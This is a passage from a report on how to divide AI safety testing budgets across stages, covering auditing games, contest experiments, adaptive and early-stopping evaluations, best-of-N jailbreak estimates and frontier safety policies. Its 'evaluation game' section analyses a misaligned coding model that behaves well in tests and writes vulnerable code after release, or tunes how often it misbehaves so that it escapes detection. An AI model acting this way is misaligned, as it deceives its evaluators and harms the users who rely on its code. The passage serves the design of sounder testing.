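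Doubling the penalty halves the rate of checking but doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour, which depends only on the auditor's payoffs. If a catch is worth ten times the cost of a check and false alarms cost nothing extra, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time. By the same formulas, an auditor who could commit to checking slightly more than 25% of the time would remove the solver's reason to misbehave. This is an argument for setting aside money for random checks in advance, so that nobody can cut them after a run of clean results.

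### What a pass proves

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an "evaluation game" in which a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test tasks. The company releases the assistant, and then uses it 10,000 times, only if it writes secure code in every test. The assistant is equally likely to be aligned, and always write secure code, or misaligned, and do best by writing vulnerable code after release. The game requires only that the assistant acts as if it had such preferences, not that it has desires or is conscious.

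The value of a clean result depends on what the tester assumes about the misaligned model:

| Behaviour of a misaligned model | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of tasks, whatever the setting | 0.004% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| Strategic, and can tell tests from real use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
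| Strategic, and cannot tell them apart | 37% | 27% | About 10 |

The first row is the standard calculation for a fixed failure rate. In the second, the model behaves well in every test and badly in every real task, so the tester learns nothing about its intentions. A pass can still show that the model is *able* to write secure code.

In the third row, the model has to use the same probability of misbehaving, p, in tests and in real use. If it gains nothing from behaving well after release, it maximises

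(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p × 10,000

which is the chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of vulnerabilities. The maximum is at p = 1/1,001. A pass is then only modest evidence that the model is aligned, but it is good evidence that the model will rarely misbehave. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, a misaligned model would still pass 37% of the time but would introduce only about one vulnerability. The extra tests improve its behaviour without making it easier to catch.

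The 37% figure is very sensitive to the assumption that the model values good behaviour after release exactly as much as not being released. Suppose misbehaving once in real use is worth 1 to the model. If behaving well there is worth 0.01 instead of zero, then under the formula the model never misbehaves and always passes. If it is worth −0.01, the model misbehaves on 1.1% of tasks and passes about once in 57,000 tries. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), which developed the underlying theory, calls the first effect disciplining and the second screening. Testing can help through either effect, but the tester may not know which one is occurring.

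Real models may fall between the second and third rows, because some tasks reveal whether they are tests or real use and others do not. Suppose 1% of real tasks contain something that never appears in a test, and a misaligned model misbehaves only on those. It will pass any number of tests and then introduce about 100 vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. If the revealing details instead appear mainly in tests, the model may misbehave on tasks without them, since those probably come from real use. More tests can then catch it, because some tests also lack those details.

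Chen and colleagues prove that if every clue the model could see in real use also appears often enough in tests, running enough tests will expose almost every misaligned model that would rather not be released than behave well. For a late gate, this favours spending on realism before spending on more trials. But the tester must also be able to recognise bad behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned model would never need to behave well if it had a harmful option that looked the same as good behaviour.

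### A random number of tests

The third row of the table also requires that the model cannot remember earlier tests, which a tester can arrange by running separate copies. A model that remembers them and knows which test is last can behave well until testing ends. Chen and colleagues show that a tester can avoid this by randomising the number of tests. Suppose the tester draws a number from 0 to 99 at random, runs that many tests and, if all are clean, gives the model one real task. A misaligned model does best by misbehaving at once, since waiting risks behaving well on the real task, and the tester then catches it 99 times out of 100.

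The rest of the time, the draw is zero and the tester has to release the model without testing it. A tester who suspects that the model is misaligned would refuse, but the scheme works only if the tester goes through with the release. If the tester is free to change the plan, a pass on the last possible test is no evidence that the model is aligned, because any misaligned model would behave well until that test was over. Chen and colleagues prove that the tests then do no better than a decision based on the tester's initial beliefs. Testing separate copies without memories avoids this problem and screens out misaligned models even when the tester cannot commit to a plan.

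This approach works only if the tester can simulate the task convincingly and judge the result, and if the model's actions have real consequences only after release. Chen and colleagues doubt that long, economically valuable tasks will always meet these conditions.

### How strong an adversary to assume

Planning for the worst case can waste money on failures that nobody will cause. In the two-domain example, suppose only one failure in a million is in medicine, but missing it does 1,000 units of harm. The plan that makes an adversary indifferent between the domains sends the team to medicine 99.8% of the time. If there is no adversary, that plan allows about 2 units of harm per release, compared with 0.001 for always checking coding. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that security games assume a very strong adversary. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic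 attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) reports similar criticism of game theory in counter-terrorism, where it can overstate attackers' knowledge and computing ability.

Shan and Zhuang's answer is to include both possibilities. Their defender minimises

q × (expected harm if the attacker chooses the worst target) + (1 − q) × (expected harm at fixed attack rates)

where q is the probability that the attacker responds to the defences. They applied this to 47 US urban areas and a security budget of $675 million. Wrongly assuming a strategic attacker generally cost less than wrongly assuming a non-strategic one, even when the attacker was much more likely than not to be non-strategic. In the extreme example with medicine, the worst-case plan is better once q exceeds about 0.2%. That is a low bar, but a tester could reasonably think that the true figure is lower still for a failure that nobody knows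 how to cause.

Past rates can also mislead a tester whose adversary can learn, even if that adversary is not especially powerful. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, a defender who expects B and protects only against it saves an expected 540,000 lives. Splitting the protection saves 576,000, because the attacker switches to A whenever B won't work. If the attacker can learn little, protecting only against B is right. Brown and Cox recommend listing the attack probabilities that are consistent with what the attacker might know and choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case loss across that list, which is less extreme than preparing for any possible attack.

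Researchers also disagree about whether to treat the model as an adversary. Some would wait for more evidence that models behave strategically before designing tests for it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that testers might not notice such behaviour when it first appears, and that countermeasures take time to develop. They also take seriously the opposite worry, that sufficiently capable models will always recognise a test, so better tests would only create a false sense of safety, but they consider the evidence for this far from conclusive. They warn against treating their own simple games as predictions about real systems.

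## Laboratory and sports evidence on how contestants spend

Game theory predicts what rivals will do if they all choose their plans well. Economists have checked these predictions by watching people play contests for small sums and by studying sports tournament records. Both kinds of evidence concern rivals who spend to survive, as sponsors do, rather than testers.

### The burnout experiment

Amegashie and colleagues tested their two-stage model on students at the University of Guelph in Canada. They ran twelve sessions of eight periods each, six with four players and six with eight. In every period, each player received 50 tokens, worth two Canadian cents apiece, and bid for one of two places in the second stage. Players lost the tokens they bid. They could cash in the rest but not carry them into the next period.

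The prize's value varied by player, and players drew new values each period. The values ran from 100 to 300 tokens in groups of four and from 200 to 600 in groups of eight, which kept expected earnings similar. The experimenters announced the winning bids after each stage in half of the sessions of each group size. They also did so in a thirteenth session, played by four economics professors.

The stricter test in their theory selects burnout for any number of players. Burnout here means bidding all 50 tokens in the first stage. The table shows how much active players (those who bid more than one token) put into the first stage in the last period.

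| Players | Winning bids announced? | Average first-stage bid in each session |
|---|---|---|
| Four students | No | 32.0, 27.8, 32.3 |
| Four students | Yes | 25.3, 45.7, 35.5 |
| Four professors | Yes | 20.0 |
| Eight students | No | 48.8, 46.7, 48.6 |
| Eight students | Yes | 50.0, 50.0, 48.4 |

Every group of eight finished within 3.5 tokens of burnout, while only one group of four came close. All six student groups of eight finished above all six student groups of four. If group size made no difference, that would happen by chance only once in 924 times. (The abstract of the 2005 version swaps the results for the two group sizes, but its text and tables agree with the figures here.)

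Amegashie and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate the final distance from burnout at about 14.5 tokens for groups of four and roughly zero for groups of eight. They counted a bid of zero as consistent with burnout, because a player with a low prize value may sensibly stay out, and measured every other bid's distance from 0 or 50, whichever was nearer. Active players in the groups of four were on average about 17 tokens short of spending everything.

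Burnout took time to develop. In the first period, the average bid was about 25 tokens in both group sizes, roughly what random choice would produce. In the second period, it was 33.5 in groups of eight and 24.5 in groups of four. Over the whole session, bids in groups of eight moved about 1.4 tokens closer to burnout each period, while bids in groups of four showed no clear trend.

Announcing the winning bids changed neither the final distance nor the speed. The experimenters had expected announcements to raise bids, as they sometimes do in ordinary auctions. In this contest, a player who learns that bids of 39 and 40 won the two places has a reason to bid about 40 next time rather than 50, because overbidding leaves too little for the final.

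If six of the eight players burn out, it costs them 300 tokens in total, compared with 100 if everyone waits for the final. The professors all settled on a first-stage bid of 20, the lowest of any session, although the best equilibrium for their group required a bid of only 1. Because only one session used professors, it is impossible to tell whether the low bid came from their training, their being colleagues, or luck.

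### Why eight players spent more than four

Amegashie and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of group size, one of which concerns how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose some players bid at random between 0 and 50, and a slightly more thoughtful player assumes that everybody else does. To reach the final, this player has to beat all but one of the others, which means outbidding the second-highest of their bids. That bid averages 25 in a group of four and 37.5 in a group of eight. Allowing for the final as well, the player's best bid is about 29 in a group of four and 40 in a group of eight. Players who reason further ahead arrive at the same bids, since they expect their rivals to bid 29 or 40 and do best by matching them.

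This fits the early periods reasonably well but can't explain full burnout. From the third period on, the average active bid in groups of eight was above 40 about 94% of the time.

The other explanation is that players fear being outbid. Suppose everyone has been bidding the same amount, and a player thinks each rival has a 50% chance of bidding more next time. If the player doesn't raise their own bid, their chance of reaching the final is 19% in a group of four and only 1% in a group of eight, compared with 50% and 25% if nobody raised their bid. The fear is therefore much stronger in the larger group, and since the player doesn't know how much the others will bid, the safe response is to bid everything. The 50% figure is an assumption, though, and the experimenters did not ask players what they expected.

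The two group sizes also differed in more than the number of rivals. Two players advanced to the final in each, which was half of a group of four but only a quarter of a group of eight. Prizes were twice as large in groups of eight while the budget stayed at 50 tokens, so a place in the final was worth more relative to what players could spend on it. An experiment with eight players and four places in the final, or with the same prizes in both group sizes, would help separate these causes.

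### Overspending in other experiments

Parco, Rapoport and Amaldoss (2005), in *Two-stage contests with budget constraints*, studied a game closer to an ordinary knockout tournament. Identical players competed in separate first-stage groups, and the winners met in the second stage. According to Amegashie and colleagues, this game has only one equilibrium, which doesn't involve burnout, but players spent more in the first stage than the equilibrium predicts. Amaldoss and Rapoport found the same in a later experiment, where first-stage spending was higher when more players competed. They suggested that people enjoy winning for its own sake, and enjoy it more against a larger field. Amegashie and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because the enjoyment would have to be unrealistically large.

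*Heterogeneity in rent-seeking contests with multiple stages* (Hörtnagl-Pozzo, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2023) gives more detailed figures. In its experiment, 400 students in Innsbruck played 30 rounds of the four-player, winner-take-all raffle for a prize of 240 units. Each player started a round with 240 units, could use them in either stage and kept whatever was left. The predicted spending for players with equal costs was 15 units in the semi-final and 60 in the final. On average they spent about 34 units in the semi-final, more than double the prediction, and about 80 in the final, a third above it. On these averages, a finalist put 30% of their total spending into the semi-final instead of the predicted 20%.

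Practice reduced the excess spending in the semi-final but not in the final. *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* reports the same pattern in another two-stage elimination contest, along with evidence that players value winning itself.

A taste for winning could help explain the Innsbruck figures. In a rough calculation (not from these papers), if each match won is worth an extra 80 units to a player, equilibrium spending is 40 in the semi-final and 80 in the final, close to the 34 and 80 observed. The pleasure of winning a semi-final works like a prize for the runner-up. If the budget had no other use, the same taste for winning would raise the semi-final's share of spending from 50% to 60%.

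In *Experimental Research on Contests*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) list mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than others as explanations for overspending, alongside the joy of winning. Their survey confirms that people regularly overspend in raffle contests, but not necessarily in every type of contest. Overspending usually declines with practice in single-stage contests, but it persists in some contests with more stages.

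The Innsbruck experiment also tested unequal players. In one version, each semi-final paired a favourite with an underdog who paid 2.5 times as much for each raffle ticket. Favourites spent 27 units in the semi-final and underdogs spent 29. The predicted amounts were 7.5 and 2.8, with the favourite spending more, as in Rosen's model. At the actual amounts, a favourite wins about 70% of semi-finals instead of the predicted 87%. Hörtnagl-Pozzo and colleagues suggest that people may get particular satisfaction from beating a rival who has an advantage.

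That result resembles Harbaugh and Klumpp's prediction but doesn't confirm their fixed-budget model, because the students could take unspent money home.

### College basketball before and after 1969

Effort in sport comes closer to a fixed budget, because energy a team saves is of little use once it is out of the tournament. Harbaugh and Klumpp studied the US college basketball championship, where the semi-final and final of each regional tournament took place on consecutive days until 1968. In 1969, the organisers added a rest day between them. Teams then had less need to save energy and preparation time for the final, so favourites should have won their semi-finals by larger margins.

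The rest day came after the semi-final, and teams usually had about a week off before the semi-final under both schedules, so the change could not have made them fresher for it. Any effect on semi-finals must have come from teams planning ahead.

Harbaugh and Klumpp compared semi-finals from the 17 years before the change with those from the 17 years after it, 249 in all. They repeated the comparison using only the ten years on each side, which left 151 semi-finals. They identified the favourite from a national poll of the top 20 teams and left out matches between two unranked teams. Their regressions allowed for a steady trend over time and, in some versions, for the difference in the teams' rankings.

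Favourites' winning margins grew by about five points, with estimates ranging from 4.4 to 7.8 depending on the window and the treatment of unusual scores. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. In the standard regressions that include rankings, a change this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the rest day had no effect. Giving less weight to extreme results, such as a 49-point win by the top-ranked team in 1967, lowers that probability to below one in 20.

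Much depends on the long-term trend. Teams were becoming more equal, and favourites' margins shrank by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points a year, so the estimated jump in 1969 equalled about twelve years of that decline. The counts of upsets also depend on the period chosen. Semi-final upsets fell from 13 in the five years before the change to 8 in the five years after it, which fits the theory, but over the full 17 years on each side they rose from 28 to 39.

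Scores are also an indirect measure of effort, so Harbaugh and Klumpp checked how much teams relied on their starting players, whom a coach might rest for the final. Before 1969, starters on favourites scored about 5% less of their team's points than starters on underdogs, and the difference disappeared afterwards. This is perhaps the most direct sign that favourites had been holding back, although the change was usually not statistically significant. The model's predictions about finals are harder to check. Under the model, finals between one region's favourite and an underdog should have become rarer, but there were 7 in the five years before the change and 8 in the five years after.

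Other changes could have affected the results. The championship grew from about 25 teams to 32 in 1975 and 64 in 1985, so an unranked team that reached a regional semi-final in the later years had often survived more competition. The poll doesn't separate teams that just missed the top 20 from much weaker ones. The narrower window largely avoids the growth in the number of teams, and its estimates are somewhat larger than those for the full period. But the study has no comparison with a similar tournament that kept the old schedule, so the estimated effect of the rest day would include the effect of any other sudden change around 1969.

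Laboratory evidence gives some reason to doubt that people save effort so carefully. *Competition and Fatigue*, by Angelova, Giebe and Ivanova-Stenzel, reports an experiment in which players should have rested before and after a contest with higher rewards. They worked harder in that contest but didn't rest before or after it. Coaches have more experience than laboratory subjects and can rest a tired player directly, so the two findings may both be right. Professional tennis offers a little more evidence that players look ahead. Hörtnagl-Pozzo and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Brown and Minor in which past and future opponents affected the chances of winning a match as their model predicted, but the data did not include effort.

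### From students and athletes to safety teams

None of these experiments involved people preparing AI models for safety tests. The closest parallel would be a company where many teams compete for a few places in the next round of testing. The Guelph results suggest that such teams might put too much work into the first round, especially if the company adds teams without adding places.

The small amounts of money involved are one reason for caution. Each Guelph student had a budget of one Canadian dollar per period and earned about C$13 on average for the hour. Overspending by ten tokens cost 20 cents. A team preparing a model may be committing months of work and risking its reputation, and its members can discuss the plan before they act. Higher stakes could make them more careful or more afraid of an early exit, and the student data don't show which effect would be larger.

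Practice also matters. Students in groups of eight approached burnout only after several identical rounds with quick feedback. A company might release only a few models a year, and its tests and rivals may change each time. Its teams might never reach the students' pattern, or might keep making mistakes that practice would have corrected.

At a safety gate with a fixed threshold and no limit on how many teams can pass, teams also have no reason to fear being outbid. They would still have to guess how much work the threshold requires, and none of these experiments studied that problem.

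Companies could collect better evidence from their own records. If a developer logged how many hours each team spent preparing for each gate, it could compare how teams divided their time before and after a change in the number of places, much as Harbaugh and Klumpp used the new rest day. Unlike the basketball data, the logs would measure effort directly, and the stakes would be realistic, which they were not in the laboratory.

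## Trials of staged and adaptive testing on AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how dividing a testing budget in different ways changes the results on real AI systems. In their trials, testers greatly reduced the testing needed by focusing on the most informative tests or by stopping once an estimate had settled. The evidence that an early gate that uses few resources predicts the result of a later, more demanding one is much weaker, and several of the studies measured general ability or driving instead of the hazards that a safety gate is meant to catch.

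### Finding serious failures with few trials

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) asked how a tester should allocate a small number of trials when evaluating an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They took 70 scenarios from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which the agent interacts with a simulated customer, and collected 824 trials with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then replayed these records under different testing plans, using one of a scenario's recorded results each time a plan selected that scenario.

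Each scenario also has a fixed impact score: 5 if the task calls for an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a booking and needs a payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. The aim is to find failures with the highest total impact.

Their main method is a form of Thompson sampling, a technique from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. After a random first trial, it repeats these steps:

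1. A simple statistical model predicts each scenario's failure rate from the results so far and from features such as whether the task involves a payment.
2. The method combines this prediction with the scenario's own record, giving the prediction the weight of two trials.
3. For each scenario, it draws a failure rate at random from the range that the evidence makes plausible.
4. It multiplies each drawn rate by the scenario's impact score, and the tester runs the scenario with the highest product.

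Suppose an untested scenario has an impact of 5 and a predicted failure rate of 50%. Its drawn failure rate averages 50%, so the product of impact and drawn rate averages 2.5. After four trials without a failure, that average would fall to 1.25. For a scenario with an impact of 3, the same predicted failure rate and failures in all three of its trials, the product averages 2.1. Because the draws are random, the tester still sometimes returns to the less promising scenarios, but less often as the evidence about them grows.

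The table shows the share of the maximum possible impact that each plan found. The maximum is what an "oracle" with advance access to every recorded result could have found in the same number of trials. The simple rule makes one choice in ten at random and otherwise picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate.

| Trials | Even split | Simple rule | Thompson sampling with features |
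|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With 50 trials, about 6% of the records, Thompson sampling found 3.5 times as much impact as an even split. With 700, it found only 1.2 times as much, because by then any plan had used most of the records. Much of the early gain came from avoiding the 24 scenarios that never failed, which took 34% of the trials under an even split and 2.8% under Thompson sampling. The simple rule did almost as well at 50 trials, so a tester could get most of the benefit without the statistical model.

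The method is likely to help safety testers less when failures are rare. By the paper's cost figures, the even split found about 22 failures in 50 trials, so this agent failed more than 40% of the time and provided many failures for adaptive testing to use. If the agent failed once in 1,000 trials, 50 trials would usually reveal no failures, leaving only the impact scores to guide the choice.

The total also counts repeated failures of the same scenario. The oracle scores 250 for 50 trials, from 50 failures with an impact of 5 each, and many of these may show the same problem. An even split of 50 trials covers 50 different scenarios. A tester who wants a list of distinct problems might therefore gain much less from the adaptive method than these figures suggest. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures may not mean finding more varied ones, and warn against treating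 a scenario with few trials as safe. Their results also come from one model and one kind of task.

### Stopping once the estimate is precise

A tester can also save trials by ending a test early. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents optstop, a tool from AISI that stops a test when the score is precise enough, whatever the score is. Wald's sequential test instead stops when the evidence clearly favours one of two failure rates. By default, optstop calculates a range that has a 97% probability of containing the true score under its statistical model. In Pilditch's experiment, testing ended when that range was narrower than five percentage points or had almost stopped shrinking.

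The experiment covered nine settings: three types of score, each at low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions or tasks with ten attempts at each, or roughly 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial and worked out afterwards where the tool would have stopped, so differences between runs don't affect the comparison. Early stopping would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

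The number of trials fell most in tests that scored writing quality on a continuous scale, which needed only 54 to 142. Each of these tests therefore skipped at least 58 of the 200 writing tasks. This hardly matters for an average score, but a test would miss a danger that only one of the skipped tasks exposes.

The tool has a safeguard for rare successes, such as a model that can carry out a dangerous task once in several hundred attempts. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the range by five before comparing it with the limit. The safeguard never applied in the main experiment, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

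A simplified calculation shows how much protection such a safeguard could give. If the model never succeeds during the test, and the tester began by treating every success rate as equally likely, the ordinary limit would end the test after about 80 trials and the safeguard would extend it to about 420. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have a 92% chance of never succeeding in 80 trials, and still a 66% chance in 420.

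*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a similar saving in tests for unsafe answers. Its estimates of failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. However, a prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing none in 50 samples, in which case the estimate would look stable at zero.

### Predicting a thousand attacks from a hundred

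Attackers can repeat an attack thousands of times, but testers often can't afford to. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to predict the result of a long attack from a shorter one. They measure the result as the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

Their method starts with n attempts at each request, typically 100. It then estimates how the chance of success per attempt varies between requests, assuming that these chances follow a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). If the attack has succeeded on a share A of the requests after n attempts, the predicted share after N attempts is

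1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and describes how fast the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks with more attempts. If 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the predicted share after 1,000 attempts is 84% when α is 0.4, but only 68% when α is 0.1. The success rate at 100 attempts is therefore not enough to predict the result of a longer attack, and the tester also needs to record how often each request succeeded.

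Feng and colleagues' predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. This is some of the best evidence that a short AI safety test can substitute for one ten times as long. However, the two tests are unusually similar, since the longer one only repeats the same attack more times.

A single attempt per request is a poor guide to which attack will succeed on more requests over many attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one type of attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. Suppose, for example, that attack A always works on 30% of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5% chance on every attempt at every request. A leads by 30% to 5% after one attempt, but after 15 attempts B has succeeded on 54% of requests, while A is still at 30%. A tester who used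 a one-attempt trial to choose an attack for a long red-teaming exercise would choose A, even though B would succeed on more requests.

Predictions from 100 attempts can also fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied Feng and colleagues' approach to another attack and found that a single Beta distribution did not fit. Some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100, so the study had to add a separate group of requests with no chance of success. But 100 failed attempts can't show whether a request belongs in that group. A request with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 74% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

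Some attacks use each refusal to refine the next prompt. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one such attack got slightly more than half of its successes against Claude Fable 5 at the first step, and the gains had fallen sharply by the third. This supports starting with a short screening stage, since if a model has serious weaknesses, some will probably show up quickly. It is weaker support for skipping the later steps, which produced almost half of the successes.

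### Short runs that favoured the wrong candidates

An early ranking can be badly wrong when a later stage differs from the early one in more than length. In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) followed 12 configurations of a small language model through training runs of increasing length on two computers with different graphics processors. After five- and ten-minute runs, nine configurations repeated the ten-minute stage. Four then reached the 60-minute stage, and three trained for 12 hours.

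The trial measured how well each model predicted unfamiliar text. It was not a safety test, but the procedure closely resembles a pipeline of gates. The table gives the average rank of the four configurations that reached the 60-minute stage. The ten-minute column refers to the stage with nine configurations.

| Size of model (parameters) | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
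| 50 million | 9th | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| 40 million | 10th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |
| 33 million | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| 26 million | 6th | 2nd | 4th | Not run |

The two best models after 12 hours had ranked ninth and tenth out of 12 after five minutes. If Chavarro Polania had used Sequential Halving and kept the top six at that point, both would have been eliminated. But the 60-minute stage ranked the three finalists in the same order as the final results.

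A likely reason is that smaller models process more text per minute, which helps them in short runs, while larger ones benefit more from long training. Repeating the five-minute test would not remove such a bias, because every repeat would favour the same models. The study can't confirm this explanation, since each longer stage also used new random starting points. Chavarro Polania does not attribute the changes in rank to running time alone.

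The rules gave the eventual winner, the best configuration from a previous study, some protection from early elimination. They reserved places for it and for the eventual runner-up, which otherwise would not have been among the best four after ten minutes. A tester could similarly send an older, well-understood model through every gate. If that model does unexpectedly badly at an early gate, the gate may be measuring the wrong thing.

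The whole exercise took 169.2 hours of processor time. The final stage used 144 hours (85%), the 60-minute stage used 16, and all the earlier stages together used about nine. The most useful early screen was therefore the 60-minute stage, which was long enough to resemble the final stage but used about a ninth of the processor time.

Training all nine configurations from the repeated ten-minute stage for 12 hours would have taken 432 hours instead of 144. Nobody trained the rejected configurations for longer, so it is unknown whether any of them would have produced a better model.

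### A pilot that found a problem its gate ignored

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, used short pilots to choose how to make models safer. Each pilot combines one source of successful attacks with one training method. By default, a pilot uses 512 attacks and at most 128 training updates, while a full run uses all the available attacks and up to 512 updates. No more than two combinations go forward.

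The pilot gate checks only whether the model has become more resistant to attack. After the full run, the model's scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions must also each have fallen by no more than three percentage points.

The paper describes one case with Alibaba's Qwen model. In the pilot, the chosen combination had an attack success rate of 16% on a difficult set of 50 requests, while two alternatives had 30%. In the full run, its rate rose to 26%. The increase, from eight successful attacks to 13, could easily be chance, and the full run also used a different mix of training data. The case study gives no full-run results for the alternatives, so readers cannot tell whether the pilot picked the best one.

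The model from the full run failed the gate because its instruction-following score had dropped from 98% to 92%. The pilot model had already shown the same problem, scoring 90%, but the pilot gate did not check instruction following.

A stricter pilot gate might not have been better. All three pilots scored below 95%, the minimum for passing the final gate, so applying that minimum to the pilots would have ended the search. Instead, Zheng and colleagues gave the failed model another round of training, which raised its instruction-following score to 96% and cut the attack success rate to 4%. Even when an early gate correctly predicts a later failure, it can stop a candidate that more work would have repaired, so a warning may be more useful than a rejection for problems of this kind.

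Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test questions used in choosing the model also appear in the final evaluation. The final results may therefore be inflated.

### Requirements that no score can offset

Some gates use requirements that a good average score can't make up for. Madad (2025), in *InvisibleBench*, proposes such a gate for AI systems that support people caring for relatives. It has three tiers of conversation, and the estimated cost of each test rises only slowly with length:

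| Tier | Length | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–5 turns | $0.03–0.05 |
| 2 | 8–12 turns | $0.05–0.08 |
| 3 | 20 or more turns over several sessions | $0.06–0.10 |

A model fails at once if, in any tier, it misses an explicit sign of crisis, gives medical advice, provides harmful information or encourages emotional dependence. To pass, it must also score at least 70% overall.

Madad tested four models on 17 scenarios. Three averaged above 70%. One of these, DeepSeek Chat v3, averaged 75.9% but recognised only 42.5% of explicit crisis signals. All four models gave some forbidden medical advice. An early gate based only on the average would have passed three models that the automatic failure conditions should stop.

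The longer conversations seem to test for different problems than the short ones. In 15 preliminary tests, short conversations mostly exposed diagnostic language, such as telling a user that their symptoms sounded like depression. Medium-length ones exposed advice about treatment and doses, and the longest exposed inappropriate mentions of a user's past crises and language that fostered dependence. A clean result in tier 1 would therefore be weak evidence that a model avoids the later failures. Running all 17 scenarios across every tier costs only $0.50 to $1.30 per model.

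The benchmark also saves money on scoring by first using simple rules to check for forbidden phrases and sending only unresolved cases to an AI judge. This cuts calls to the judge by about 40%. The judge's scores still need checking against human experts, and Madad wrote all the user messages in the conversations in advance.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAGE, a method for organisations that want to run a publicly available driving model on a vehicle they already have. TRIAGE first checks whether the vehicle has the sensors the model needs and whether its computer can produce driving plans quickly enough. A model that fails either check is not evaluated further, however high its benchmark score.

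These checks take much less time than the tests that follow. Reading the sensor requirements of 13 configurations took one person an afternoon, and timing 12 of them took 32 minutes of processor time. Reproducing a model's published benchmark score can take a full day on a graphics processor. Under the ratio rule for ordering tests, checks this quick should come first even if they eliminate only a few candidates.

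Unlike the pretraining study, Huang and colleagues sent some rejected candidates to the final test. On a real vehicle, models had 1.2 seconds to get from camera image to finished plan. The two models with the highest benchmark scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, missed this deadline. The researchers still tested them on a 143-metre route with a safety driver, and neither completed any of its five trips. Of the three models that met the deadline, two completed all five trips and one completed four.

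The gate's pass-or-fail result matched the road result for all five models, but speed doesn't explain every result. ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only four milliseconds, which Huang and colleagues consider too little to account for its failures. They also added delays to a model called LTF that had completed every trip. It still completed all three trips with an extra half-second and with an extra second, although the gate would have rejected it in both cases for exceeding the limit.

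The two top-scoring models met the deadline when the researchers timed only the model's own calculations, so a slightly simpler speed check would have wrongly passed them. DriveVA took about 1.03 seconds for these calculations but about 1.5 seconds for the whole process, including preparing the images. An early gate can be short and still predict well, but it has to measure what matters at the later gate.

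Huang and colleagues also tried to rank models with ten-minute recordings of local driving. These short tests could separate broad classes of models, but they worked less well than the published benchmark scores for choosing between similar ones. This fits the theory of screening, in which a few trials are enough to drop candidates that are far behind the best, but many more are needed to separate those that are close.

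Two further tests show that offline results can mislead. When the researchers blacked out LTF's side cameras, its plans on a recorded trip stayed almost as close to the human driver's path as before, but on the road the safety driver had to take over in both trips. The researchers also trained LTF on local recordings, which reduced its average error on an unseen trip from 1.12 metres to between 0.84 and 0.88 metres and triggered neither of their warning measures. On the road, the retrained model drifted out of its lane in both trips, whereas the original had completed all five of its trips.

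## How written safety rules stage the tests

Leading AI developers publish rules about when they test their most advanced models and what they do with the results. Most of these rules centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. One threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon. The rules don't specify how much to spend at each stage, but they affect the budget by determining which models need a full assessment, how often testers repeat it and what they have to test next if a model crosses a threshold.

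Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from April 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model in September.

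The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law on frontier AI.

### Light assessments before full ones

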